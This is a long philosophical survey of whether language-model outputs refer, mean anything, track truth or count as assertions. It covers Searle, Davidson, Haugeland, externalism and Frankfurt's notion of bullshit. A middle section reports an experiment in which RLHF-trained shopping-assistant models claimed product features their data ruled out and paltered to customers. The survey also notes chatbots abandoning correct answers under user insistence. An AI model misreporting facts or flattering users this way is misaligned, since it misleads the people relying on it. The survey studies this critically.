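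In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They imagine two English-speaking castaways on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its replies are convincing until one castaway asks about building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller argue that it could not answer appropriately.

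Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this one. They therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the octopus, and ask whether its messages mean anything. This octopus resembles Block's lookup machine, because its answers are good and the objection is to how it produces them.

The models' success shows that text can carry practical information, but it does not refute the original story outright. The octopus had overheard two people chatting, whereas a model's training text is likely to include descriptions of catapults and coconuts. The models' success therefore doesn't show that anyone could work out how to build a catapult from the patterns of messages about other things.

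Bender and Koller also assume that the form of language is separable from its meaning, so an octopus with access only to form learns nothing about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute this because the arrangement of words in text partly reflects the arrangement of the world. Speakers tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and words for similar colours tend to occur together. In a 2022 experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them, and it did well at producing codes for other colours. But a matching arrangement does not by itself make words refer to particular things, because the same arrangement can match many different things.

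Another assumption is Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. If they are right, showing the octopus some coconuts would not be enough, since it would also have to use its signals to tell the castaways something.

### The robot reply

If a computer fails to understand words because it has no contact with things, engineers can try to provide that contact. The robot reply to Searle is that a computer inside a robot with a camera, a microphone, wheels and arms could learn about hamburgers as a child does, by seeing and handling them. Supporters of this reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, so they have given up strong AI's claim that running the right program is enough for understanding.

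Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. A stream of digits arrives along with the Chinese characters, and the rulebook has instructions for using both. The man doesn't know that the digits come from a video camera. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) quotes Searle's point that to him they are "just more Chinese".

The man in the room clearly doesn't learn from the tape what a hamburger is, but the reply was about the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer that it sees its old friend Shakey. If someone telephoned Searle, as the man in the room, and asked him the same question, he would describe the four walls around him. If the robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle followed his instructions, Searle would not be guilty of the damage. These differences suggest that the robot is a different agent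 from the man, if it is an agent at all.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the brain's program is not sufficient for having beliefs. But he thought a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to the world. Having a man in a robot's head look things up may be the wrong kind of connection, but it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were. Ray Kurzweil added that Searle's reasoning would also count against people, because brains work by manipulating chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle can answer that brains have the causal powers to produce minds, but he doesn't explain those powers.

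Another philosopher, Tim Crane, thought that a man who had memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant. That is probably true, but it tells us little about computers, which don't start with the advantages the man has. As *Symbol grounding in computational systems* points out, he understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language whose symbols refer to things, and wants to learn it.

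### Images, robots and tools

Many current chatbots accept photographs. If a user photographs a pear instead of an apple, the chatbot will normally give a different name, so its output depends on the fruit itself. This is at least part of the causal connection that Fodor asked for. Searle's answer still applies, because the photograph reaches the network as numbers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. One of their examples is CLIP, a 2021 network trained to match pictures with captions. Training moved the vector for a picture of a dog closer to the vector for a caption about a dog. This connected the two representations but did not settle whether either was about dogs. They also imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network trained to predict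 these recordings would have far more information about how things look and feel than a language model has, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to robots. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model turned a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, beginning with finding an apple and picking it up. The robot's successes and failures did not affect the language model's training. In a 2020 experiment, by contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues let an agent explore a virtual environment, where it received names such as "dax" for unfamiliar objects. They then rewarded it for picking up the object named in an instruction. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's word "dax" refers, because success and failure with the objects shaped its use of the word.

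These systems are several years old, but the distinction applies to newer ones. When a chatbot searches the web for Canberra, its answer depends on the current text of a page, but that is still only text, and the search doesn't change the model's weights. If developers reward a model when its program runs or its robot delivers the apple, the results of its actions do change the weights. The way a system learns may therefore matter more than whether it has a camera or an arm. Harnad would ask for much more, since his test covers everything people can do with apples.

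### Reference through chains of use

People can also say true and false things about what they have never encountered. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, for example, but we can still talk about him. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained this by the history of a name. Someone first gives the name to a person or thing, and it then passes from speaker to speaker. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was false, and his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because his use goes back through other people's use to Peano himself.

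Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, because his word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

Putnam's most famous example is Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water" and drew the same inferences. Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The difference lies outside the speakers' heads, so this view of reference is called externalism. Externalism limits what conceptual role semantics can explain, because two words that support the same inferences can refer to different things.

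Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. A sceptic may argue that models receive only the forms of words, which do not determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the training text consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use". For example, people went to Canberra and wrote about it, and others who had never been there repeated what they read. If a model belongs to the community that uses the name, its word "Canberra" refers to the city, although the model has had no experience of it. Likewise, the octopus's signal for "coconut" could refer to coconuts if the octopus counted as a member of the castaways' community.

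The argument therefore depends on what it takes to belong to a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen offer chatbots' ordinary use of language as initial evidence that they belong, but don't claim to have proved it. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything. Even if "Canberra" on the screen names the city, the software may not understand the name.

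### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that reference can pass through other people, but they think a system also needs the right function. They call the difficulty the vector grounding problem because language models compute with vectors, where older programs used symbols. Replacing meaningless symbols with meaningless numbers doesn't connect a system to the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, which we can illustrate with the word "Canberra".

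| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word with |
|---|---|
| Referential | The city |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements associated with the city |
| Relational | Other words, such as "capital" and "Australia" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by the name |
| Epistemic | Entries about the city in a database |

Only referential grounding leads directly to the world. The others connect one representation with more representations, and those need a connection of their own.

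Referential grounding requires information, among other things. Text about Canberra carries information about the city because people who dealt with the city wrote it. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on other people who have dealt with it, but those thoughts are about uranium regardless of how anyone interprets them. Information alone is not enough for grounding. Smoke carries information about fire, but it does not represent fire and cannot be mistaken about it.

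A representation has to be capable of error. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty of meeting this requirement with a state in a frog's brain that flies usually trigger, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. A bee can cause an error only if the state has the function of detecting flies. Natural selection could have given it that function if it helped frogs catch flies and so survive.

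In a language model, learning must play the role that natural selection plays in animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that learning to predict the next token generally gives a network a function that concerns the world, because the task is about text. They argue that the network acquires the function of producing true statements in post-training, when raters rank answers partly for truthfulness. An answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital then fails in that function and misrepresents the country. A model can have this function without being accurate, just as an animal can have a state whose function is to detect predators even if it often reacts to ones that aren't there. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that examples in a user's prompt, or the moves of a game such as Othello, can also set a standard of this kind.

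It is hard to say exactly which function the training gives a model. Raters reward answers that they believe, so a critic could say the function is to produce whatever raters accept. The ambiguity between "true" and "convincing" would then be like the one between "fly" and "bee". Training that checks individual claims, as in *FARCA*, is more likely to give a model the function of producing true statements than training on raters' preferences alone, provided that the checks are reliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only that some models' internal states and outputs can be about the world. They explicitly do not claim that the models understand language or have any conception of truth.

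### An argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that history and training don't supply what meaning requires. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
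3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and could easily interpret her words as true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. Her intention therefore helps to determine what "bat" means. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

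They then extend the premise to all words. Any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and they think it takes a speaker's attitudes to connect it to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. The speaker doesn't have to think about this consciously. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them leads her to speak.

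For the second premise, they argue that nothing in a language model plays this role. The software that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency and doesn't follow the boundaries of meaningful units. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or images, and its vectors contain no label identifying the data as language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks of the two places and remembers the F train, while a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

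Part of this case rests on a mistake about the technology. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about mammals or sport. That is true only of the initial vector. Attention then revises it according to context, so the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up different from the one in a sentence about cricket. If that difference affects what the model produces next, it resembles the role they give to Sita's two concepts. It would also be an instance of the redescription fallacy to infer that because a model calculates likely tokens, it can have no attitudes about anything else. They are still right that two different vectors don't stand for two kinds of bat merely because they differ.

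The first premise is also more general than the examples that make it attractive. These examples show how a speaker's intention selects one of the meanings that an English sentence can have. If nothing selects a meaning, the sentence may be ambiguous rather than meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that, without intentions, nothing makes the marks English. An externalist can answer that the marks' history is enough to make them English, since a model trained on English text produced them in response to an English question.

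### Deference and conceptual role

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to the externalist with a condition that Kripke himself set. He held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that any intention required must be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to be part of a linguistic community, and that they see no clear argument that models can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention could not settle whether "bat" refers to an animal.

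Some externalists reject Kripke's condition. Millière and Buckner report Koch's argument that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers build the model to reproduce past patterns of use. The design therefore preserves the continuity that the aardvark's owner breaks. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can transmit reference without intention, and cites how children use language.

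Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose instead that a system's word refers to the dominant source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the information associated with that name, then on this theory a chatbot's message to another Muhammad about his credit score would refer to the boxer. This is a serious problem if the theory assigns one referent to each name, but less serious if it takes account of context, as the model's later vectors do.

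Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider the theory that a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is most plausible for logical words. On this theory, a person means *and* by "and" if she infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B". They reply that an electronic AND gate has the same structure. It produces a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the digits may stand for truth and falsehood or for high and low voltage. The structure expresses conjunction only if A and B are propositions. Their reply therefore depends on their earlier argument that a model's outputs don't express propositions.

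### Learning from meaningless text

People learn a great deal from chatbots, which is surprising if the outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by arguing that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote the text. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, she takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) also argues that the meaning in such exchanges comes entirely from the human, and that more capable models would not change this.

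Ersatz meaning explains how readers interpret an answer, but not why the interpreted answer is so often correct. Sita could interpret a trail left by ants in the same way, but it would not be a reliable source on zoology. A chatbot is more reliable because its output depends on what many people have written about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since a thermometer is also informative without intending anything. Their opponents think that the chatbot's text gets its meaning, as well as its reliability, from what those people wrote.

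### Models as libraries

In 2024 the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald developed this idea under the name "bibliotechnism". They regard language models as cultural technologies that, like libraries and photocopiers, pass on the meaning people have put into texts. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, but only because the photocopier preserves what Carson wrote. If someone copied the book by hand with enough mistakes, the copy would lose the original meaning. Models do not simply copy, so a defender of bibliotechnism has to explain how meaning survives when a model recombines words.

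Lederman and Mahowald's explanation is that models are causally sensitive to intelligibility, meaning whether someone could understand an expression by the conventions of a language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this with English\*, an imaginary language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the training text had been in English\*, with all its statistical patterns unchanged, the model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. They conclude that the model responds to the patterns and not to intelligibility.

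This objection seems too strong. A photocopier would also produce the same copies if the original were in English\*, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies preserve meaning. The case also resembles Twin Earth, where the same words, used in the same inferences, refer to different things because the words have different histories. An externalist would expect a model trained on English\* to produce sentences with English\* meanings, even if its weights were identical to those of a model trained on English.

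Lederman and Mahowald identified a harder problem themselves. Models appear able to introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have made from typed characters. No earlier text used the name for that part, so there is no existing reference to pass on. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most manageable way to explain its behaviour. It could then intend a new name to refer to something. This response is close to Dennett's account of belief, and it implies that the comparison with a library is incomplete, because libraries don't name anything.

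Most answers involve no new names, but many contain new sentences. Perhaps nobody had ever written that Canberra lies on the northern coast until a model did. On the library view, that sentence can be about Canberra and false, because its words have long histories of use and English grammar determines how they combine. A false sentence in a library book has an author who made the claim and can be asked to defend it. The people whose writing trained the model supplied the words about Canberra, but possibly none of them made this claim.

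## The view that grasping truth requires answering to error

Some philosophers think that a system grasps truth only if it can be wrong from its own point of view and responds to being wrong. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a room at 25 is wrong by the standards of the people who use it, but the error makes no difference to the thermometer. A nurse who misreads it can discover her mistake, worry about the patient and take the temperature again. A false sentence from a chatbot, such as the one that put Canberra on the northern coast, lies somewhere between these cases. On these philosophers' view, a machine could produce only true sentences and still grasp truth no more than an excellent thermometer does.

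### Davidson on belief and objective truth

The American philosopher Donald Davidson defended a demanding form of this view. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he argued that a creature has thoughts only if it can interpret someone else's speech. Seven years later, Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, asked what makes an animal, or anything else, rational. He declined to decide whether computers fall short only because of how they came into existence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

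1. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false.
2. It can understand this only if it communicates with others in a language.
3. Therefore only creatures with a language have beliefs.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, supports the first premise with the example of a man who believes there is a dragon in the closet. When he opens the door and sees no dragon, he is surprised because he notices a difference between what he thought and what is true. He could not notice this without some idea that the two can differ. Davidson calls this idea the concept of objective truth, or truth that does not depend on anyone's beliefs or wishes.

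A creature without the concept can still tell things apart. But an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, because the poison simply triggered eating. Davidson argues that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night. He also imagines a robot built to survive in hostile country, with sensors, defences and the ability to learn. The robot could go wrong, but only from the point of view of the designers who gave it its purpose.

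This requirement is stricter than the one for representation. A frog's fly detector can err because natural selection gave it a function, but for Davidson that error would not be a mistake from the frog's own point of view. He adds that an animal might build an inner map of its surroundings without ever realising that it is a map or that it could be inaccurate. The board that researchers found inside Othello-GPT seems to be such a map. The network uses it, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the network can recognise that the board could be wrong.

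The second premise is that the concept comes from communication. People cannot step outside their own minds to compare their beliefs with the world. Davidson compares the senses to messengers, and someone who doubts the first messenger gains nothing by consulting more. His solution is a second speaker. Suppose a child points at a fox and says "dog", and her mother looks at the same animal and says "fox". The child now has two responses to the same animal, and so a reason to think one of them is wrong. Davidson called this triangulation, after the method of locating a point by sighting it from two places. In "Rational Animals" he admitted that he didn't know how to show that communication was the only source of the concept, though he could think of no other.

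### The objection from animals and infants

Dogs and babies seem to have beliefs. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks at the wrong tree. A natural explanation is that the dog thinks the cat is up there. Davidson replied that having one belief requires having many others. To think that the cat went up a tree, the dog would need some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, and he saw no reason to think it had them. This reply is not decisive, since the dog may think of the tree in a much simpler way than we do.

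Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that "concept of belief" has several meanings, and that evidence from developmental and comparative psychology shows Davidson's argument is unsound on each of them. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid.

The false belief test illustrates the difficulty. A child watches a puppet put a marble in a basket and leave. Someone then moves the marble to a box. When an experimenter asks where the puppet will look, most three-year-olds choose the box, as if the puppet must know what they know. Most children answer correctly a year or two later. If having beliefs required the understanding that this test measures, those three-year-olds would have none, even though they can say where the marble is. If a simpler sensitivity to what others have seen is enough, some animals without language may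 have it.

Roskies concludes only that Davidson has not given sufficient reason to deny beliefs to creatures without language. This supports the idea that language models have beliefs less than it may seem to. A dog acts on its surroundings and suffers when it gets them wrong, which is good reason to credit it with beliefs even if it has no concept of truth. A chatbot, by contrast, uses the words "true", "false" and "mistake" fluently but has much less of the practical contact with things that makes the case for the dog persuasive.

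### What Davidson thinks Turing's test leaves out

In a 1990 essay on Turing, Davidson simplifies the imitation game by removing the human competitor and asking whether a single hidden machine thinks. He grants that answers in good English, with an apparent knowledge of the world, could hardly be an accident. Thought must be responsible for them, but it may be the programmer's. The interrogator sees the words but cannot observe what connects them with things. Davidson therefore objects that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas other critics object that Turing looks only at behaviour.

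Davidson would therefore let the interrogator see the machine and what it responds to. Even this may not be enough, because a machine with a camera might display "That's a dog" whenever a dog appears only because someone programmed it to. Davidson borrows an argument from Putnam about a speaker who has met only "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. This speaker means cogs when he says "dog", even though he would use the word in front of a dog just as we do. Davidson concludes that meaning requires a history of the right sort, and that a machine with no experience or memory of dogs cannot mean *dog* by the word.

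Davidson does not rule out thinking machines. In another essay from 1990, he considers a computer that can tell a passenger that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. He argues that the computer doesn't know this because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. A language model can answer questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays, so it comes much closer to having the network of beliefs that he thinks any single belief requires.

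The model's history is a weaker point, since it learned mostly from text. Externalists such as Mandelkern and Linzen would reply that other people's contact with dogs is enough for the model's word "dog" to refer to dogs, but Davidson wants the machine itself to have learned from dealing with the world. A chatbot with a camera comes closer to his triangle. If a user holds up a quince, the chatbot prints "pear" and the user corrects it, both the fruit and the correction affect the next reply. It remains disputed whether the correction gives the chatbot any idea that it was wrong or only more input to continue from.

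### Haugeland and Smith: caring how things are

In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". His later essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) explains what this has to do with truth. A chess player who finds her opponent's bishop on a square it could not have reached insists that something has gone wrong, because she is committed to the rules that make the pieces chess pieces. A scientist whose measurement conflicts with an accepted law checks the instrument and repeats the measurement. If the conflict persists, she has to give up something, perhaps even the law. Haugeland thought that someone's claims are about objects only if they refuse to tolerate impossible results in this way.

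Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, built on Haugeland's work in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculation that computers already do extremely well. Judgment is careful thought by someone who is committed to the world and takes responsibility for getting it right. It requires telling a representation from the thing represented, and giving the thing priority when the two conflict. For example, if a satnav reckoning from its map displays a road across a lake, a driver with judgment sees the water and brakes. Smith held that the machine learning of the time was reckoning and that the approaches available then would not produce judgment.

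Both accounts require commitment to a world beyond one's representations, and a readiness to give up claims that conflict with that world. We can partly test the second requirement. Chatbots often withdraw an answer when a user objects, but a model that stops saying Canberra is Australia's capital because the user types "I'm sure it's Sydney" is responding to the user's insistence rather than to facts about Australia. A committed system would keep its answer if the user merely insisted, but change it if shown a new act of parliament moving the capital.

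Passing such a test would not settle whether the model cared about truth. If caring means having feelings, software can meet the requirement only if it can be conscious, and critics must also show that grasping truth requires feelings. If caring means a stable disposition to protect and revise claims in the right way, training might produce it. Haugeland and Smith also have to account for people who understand what truth is but sometimes do not care about it.

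### Frankfurt's bullshitter and ChatGPT

In his essay "On Bullshit" (1986), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars. A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it and says whatever suits his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the country's divinely guided founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, and he doesn't care whether his remarks are true. Bullshit need not be false, so some of them may be.

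In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this idea to chatbots. They object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the program normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. In their view, the program produces true and false sentences in the same way, by generating likely text, so it is indifferent to truth even when it is right. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their distinction between two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Hicks and his co-authors are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and think it also produces hard bullshit if it has intentions.

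The soft version is easy to defend because it requires little. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but calling its readings bullshit would be odd, because we normally call someone indifferent only if they could have cared. Frankfurt's orator, for instance, could have checked his history. If "indifferent" means only that nothing in the machine cares, the word also applies to a pocket calculator and doesn't help us decide how far to trust the machine.

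One reply draws on Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that post-training can give a model the function of producing true statements. A false answer would then be a failure to perform that function, like a wrong reading from a thermometer. This is a good answer to the claim that chatbots have nothing to do with truth, but it doesn't meet Haugeland's demand, because a thermometer also has the function of being accurate without caring about anything.

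The reply also depends on what the training rewards, since raters may prefer answers that are merely convincing. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, observes that a model trained on ratings may accurately track a fact about what the raters like. Rewards from a proof checker or a code test use a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, although it can be incomplete.

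### An index of indifference

Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it "believes". For each statement, they take the model's belief *p* to be the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and its claim *y* to be 1 if it affirms the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

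where *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it affirms the first and last, *r* is zero and the index is 1. A systematic liar, who affirms only the last two, also gets 0.01, because lies depend on beliefs as closely as honest claims do. This follows Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters.

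The main experiment tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models played shopping assistants. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had product details that the customer couldn't see. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions. The cheapest product had the feature in the first version and lacked it in the second, and in the third the details did not specify whether it did. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature.

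| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one example, a customer asked for a television with an OLED screen, and the details for two of the sets did not give the screen type. Before the training, Llama-2-7b's reply pointed this out. Afterwards, the reply suggested that both sets could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

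The training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that it mainly made the models uncommitted to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them, because the beliefs measured by multiple choice changed less than the claims did. This result counts against the strongest form of the bullshit thesis. If every output were equally indifferent to truth, the training could have done little to increase that indifference. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b was about 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature when the product had it than when it lacked it. Afterwards the difference was 30 points, so the claims still depended on the facts, but much less.

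The index is undefined for a model that affirms every statement, because a correlation requires some variation in the claims, yet such a model would be a very good example of indifference. The "belief" is also just another output of the same model, obtained by asking a different question. The results for larger models are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini has an index of 0.952 and a listed correlation of −0.48, but the formula gives 0.52 for that correlation. The other listed values are off in the same way, which may be due to a misplaced decimal point. These tests also covered only scenarios with bad news about the product, where a model's beliefs may vary too little for a correlation to be informative.

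Liang and colleagues also used another model, o3-mini, to count misleading kinds of language. One was paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. After RLHF, paltering became the most harmful kind, and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. o3-mini's results agreed fairly well with those of the majority of human judges, but the judges hardly agreed with one another.

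The experiment shows that rewarding approval can make a model's claims depend less on the information it has, but other kinds of post-training may not have this effect. The models were small and are now old, and rewarding correct product descriptions would probably have had the opposite effect.

### Truth-tracking profiles and corrective control

Reynolds proposes asking how errors get corrected and leaving aside whether the machine cares. He assesses an "arrangement", meaning a language model together with whatever search tools, records, sensors, checkers or human reviewers can affect its output on a given task. An arrangement's truth-tracking profile lists the routes through which facts can influence the output and how those routes check one another.

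He distinguishes this from grounding. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same whether it comes from a calibrated test or from a model that has learned how laboratory reports usually sound. But checking the test's logs and standards can reveal a fault in the test, whereas nothing about the sample can correct the model.

A model without search still benefits from past corrections. People found and fixed errors in atlases and encyclopedias, and the training text includes the results. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It exists only if the corrections in the source text aimed at the facts, so a model trained on propaganda may inherit mainly what persuaded people. Live answerability requires a way for a new discrepancy to affect the output now. An arrangement has corrective control when it can also detect and repair the discrepancy, which requires five features.

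Suppose Australia moved its capital to Sydney after a model's training ended. The table applies the five features to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Feature | Model alone | Model with search |
|---|---|---|
| The change reaches the arrangement | No | Yes, if the search finds a current page |
| The arrangement can register the conflict | No | Yes, if it compares "Canberra" with the page |
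| The check is independent of the source of the error | No, since asking again tends to repeat the error | Yes, unless the page copies outdated text |
| The conflict is specific enough to guide a response | No | Yes, if the page names the new capital |
| The output improves in time | No | Yes, if the answer follows the page |

"Canberra" refers to the same city in both arrangements, so they do not differ in grounding. Search provides control only over matters that its pages cover, so it could report the new capital but not the temperature in the user's room. Corrections may also be short-lived. If a user points out an error and the model revises its answer, the improvement normally lasts only for that conversation, unless the system stores it and reloads it later. Training against a proof checker or a set of tests has a similar limit, because the checker can correct the model only while the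 checker is running.

Reynolds offers this as an alternative to the bullshit thesis. On his account, a chatbot without search invents a citation because the library catalogue has no route into its answer, and the remedy is "a route, not a better attitude". This fits invented citations well but the shopping assistants less well. The product details were in their input, yet after RLHF they claimed features that those details ruled out. They had a route to the facts but lacked the last feature in the table, because training had rewarded something else. Reynolds can describe this as answering to the wrong target, which is close to what the bullshit thesis means by indifference.

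Reynolds has not yet tested the proposal on real systems. One test would give a medical chatbot either search or a measuring tool. Search should help mainly with questions that published guidelines answer, and the tool with questions about a particular patient's current state. If search helped equally with both, that would count against the proposal. Reynolds admits that a simpler theory, based only on how much relevant information the system receives, could make the same prediction. His account therefore has to predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does.

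Corrective control is also a much weaker requirement than Davidson's or Haugeland's. A thermometer that checked itself against an independent standard and reset itself would have corrective control, at least for temperature. A chatbot with search is more like this thermometer than an ordinary one, though it covers far more subjects and can describe its correction in words. Davidson would still ask whether the earlier answer was a mistake from the chatbot's own point of view, which the table of features does not show.

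## Whether a chatbot's statement is an assertion

A teacher who tells her class that Sydney is the capital of Australia has asserted something false. Her pupils can ask how she knows, and she ought to take it back if they show her an atlas. A user who gets the same sentence from a chatbot can also object, and the reply will probably contain an apology. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has asserted anything, partly because they disagree about what an assertion is.

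### Four accounts of assertion

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief. The simplest version requires speakers to believe what they assert, but Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that insincere speakers assert things they don't believe. A weaker version requires only that the speaker be capable of believing or disbelieving the sentence. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs, so he put a machine's "assertions" in scare quotes.

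Accounts based on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice also require the speaker to have certain intentions. A teacher who asserts that Canberra is the capital intends her pupils to believe it. She also intends them to recognise that intention and to believe her partly because they recognise it, so she has to think about what her pupils think.

A second account defines assertion by the norm that governs it, much as rules define chess. Philosophers have proposed different norms, under which people may assert only what they know, only what they believe, only what they have good grounds for, or only what is true. "Canberra is the capital, but I don't know whether it is" sounds absurd, which many philosophers take as evidence for the knowledge norm. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion Is Weak*, reject that norm, arguing that assertion requires no more than belief does and that rational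 belief requires only fairly modest confidence.

Someone who breaks the norm still asserts, just as a footballer who commits a foul is still playing football. A chatbot without knowledge could therefore assert, provided that the norm applies to it. Philosophers disagree about whether the norm applies only to speakers who understand it, intentionally commit to it, or are open to penalties for breaking it. The norm doesn't cover every use of a declarative sentence. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) notes that reading aloud, for instance, has its own norm, which permits false sentences.

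The third account defines assertion by the commitment the speaker takes on. Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract, which exposes the signatory to "the penalties of the social law" if the proposition is false and she has no excuse. Marsili adds that these penalties are informal. The main one is a damaged reputation as an informant, and this risk discourages false claims. A speaker who is challenged can give her own reasons, refer the questioner to the person whose word she relied on, or withdraw the claim. This account requires that the speaker can owe other people an answer, whatever goes on in her mind.

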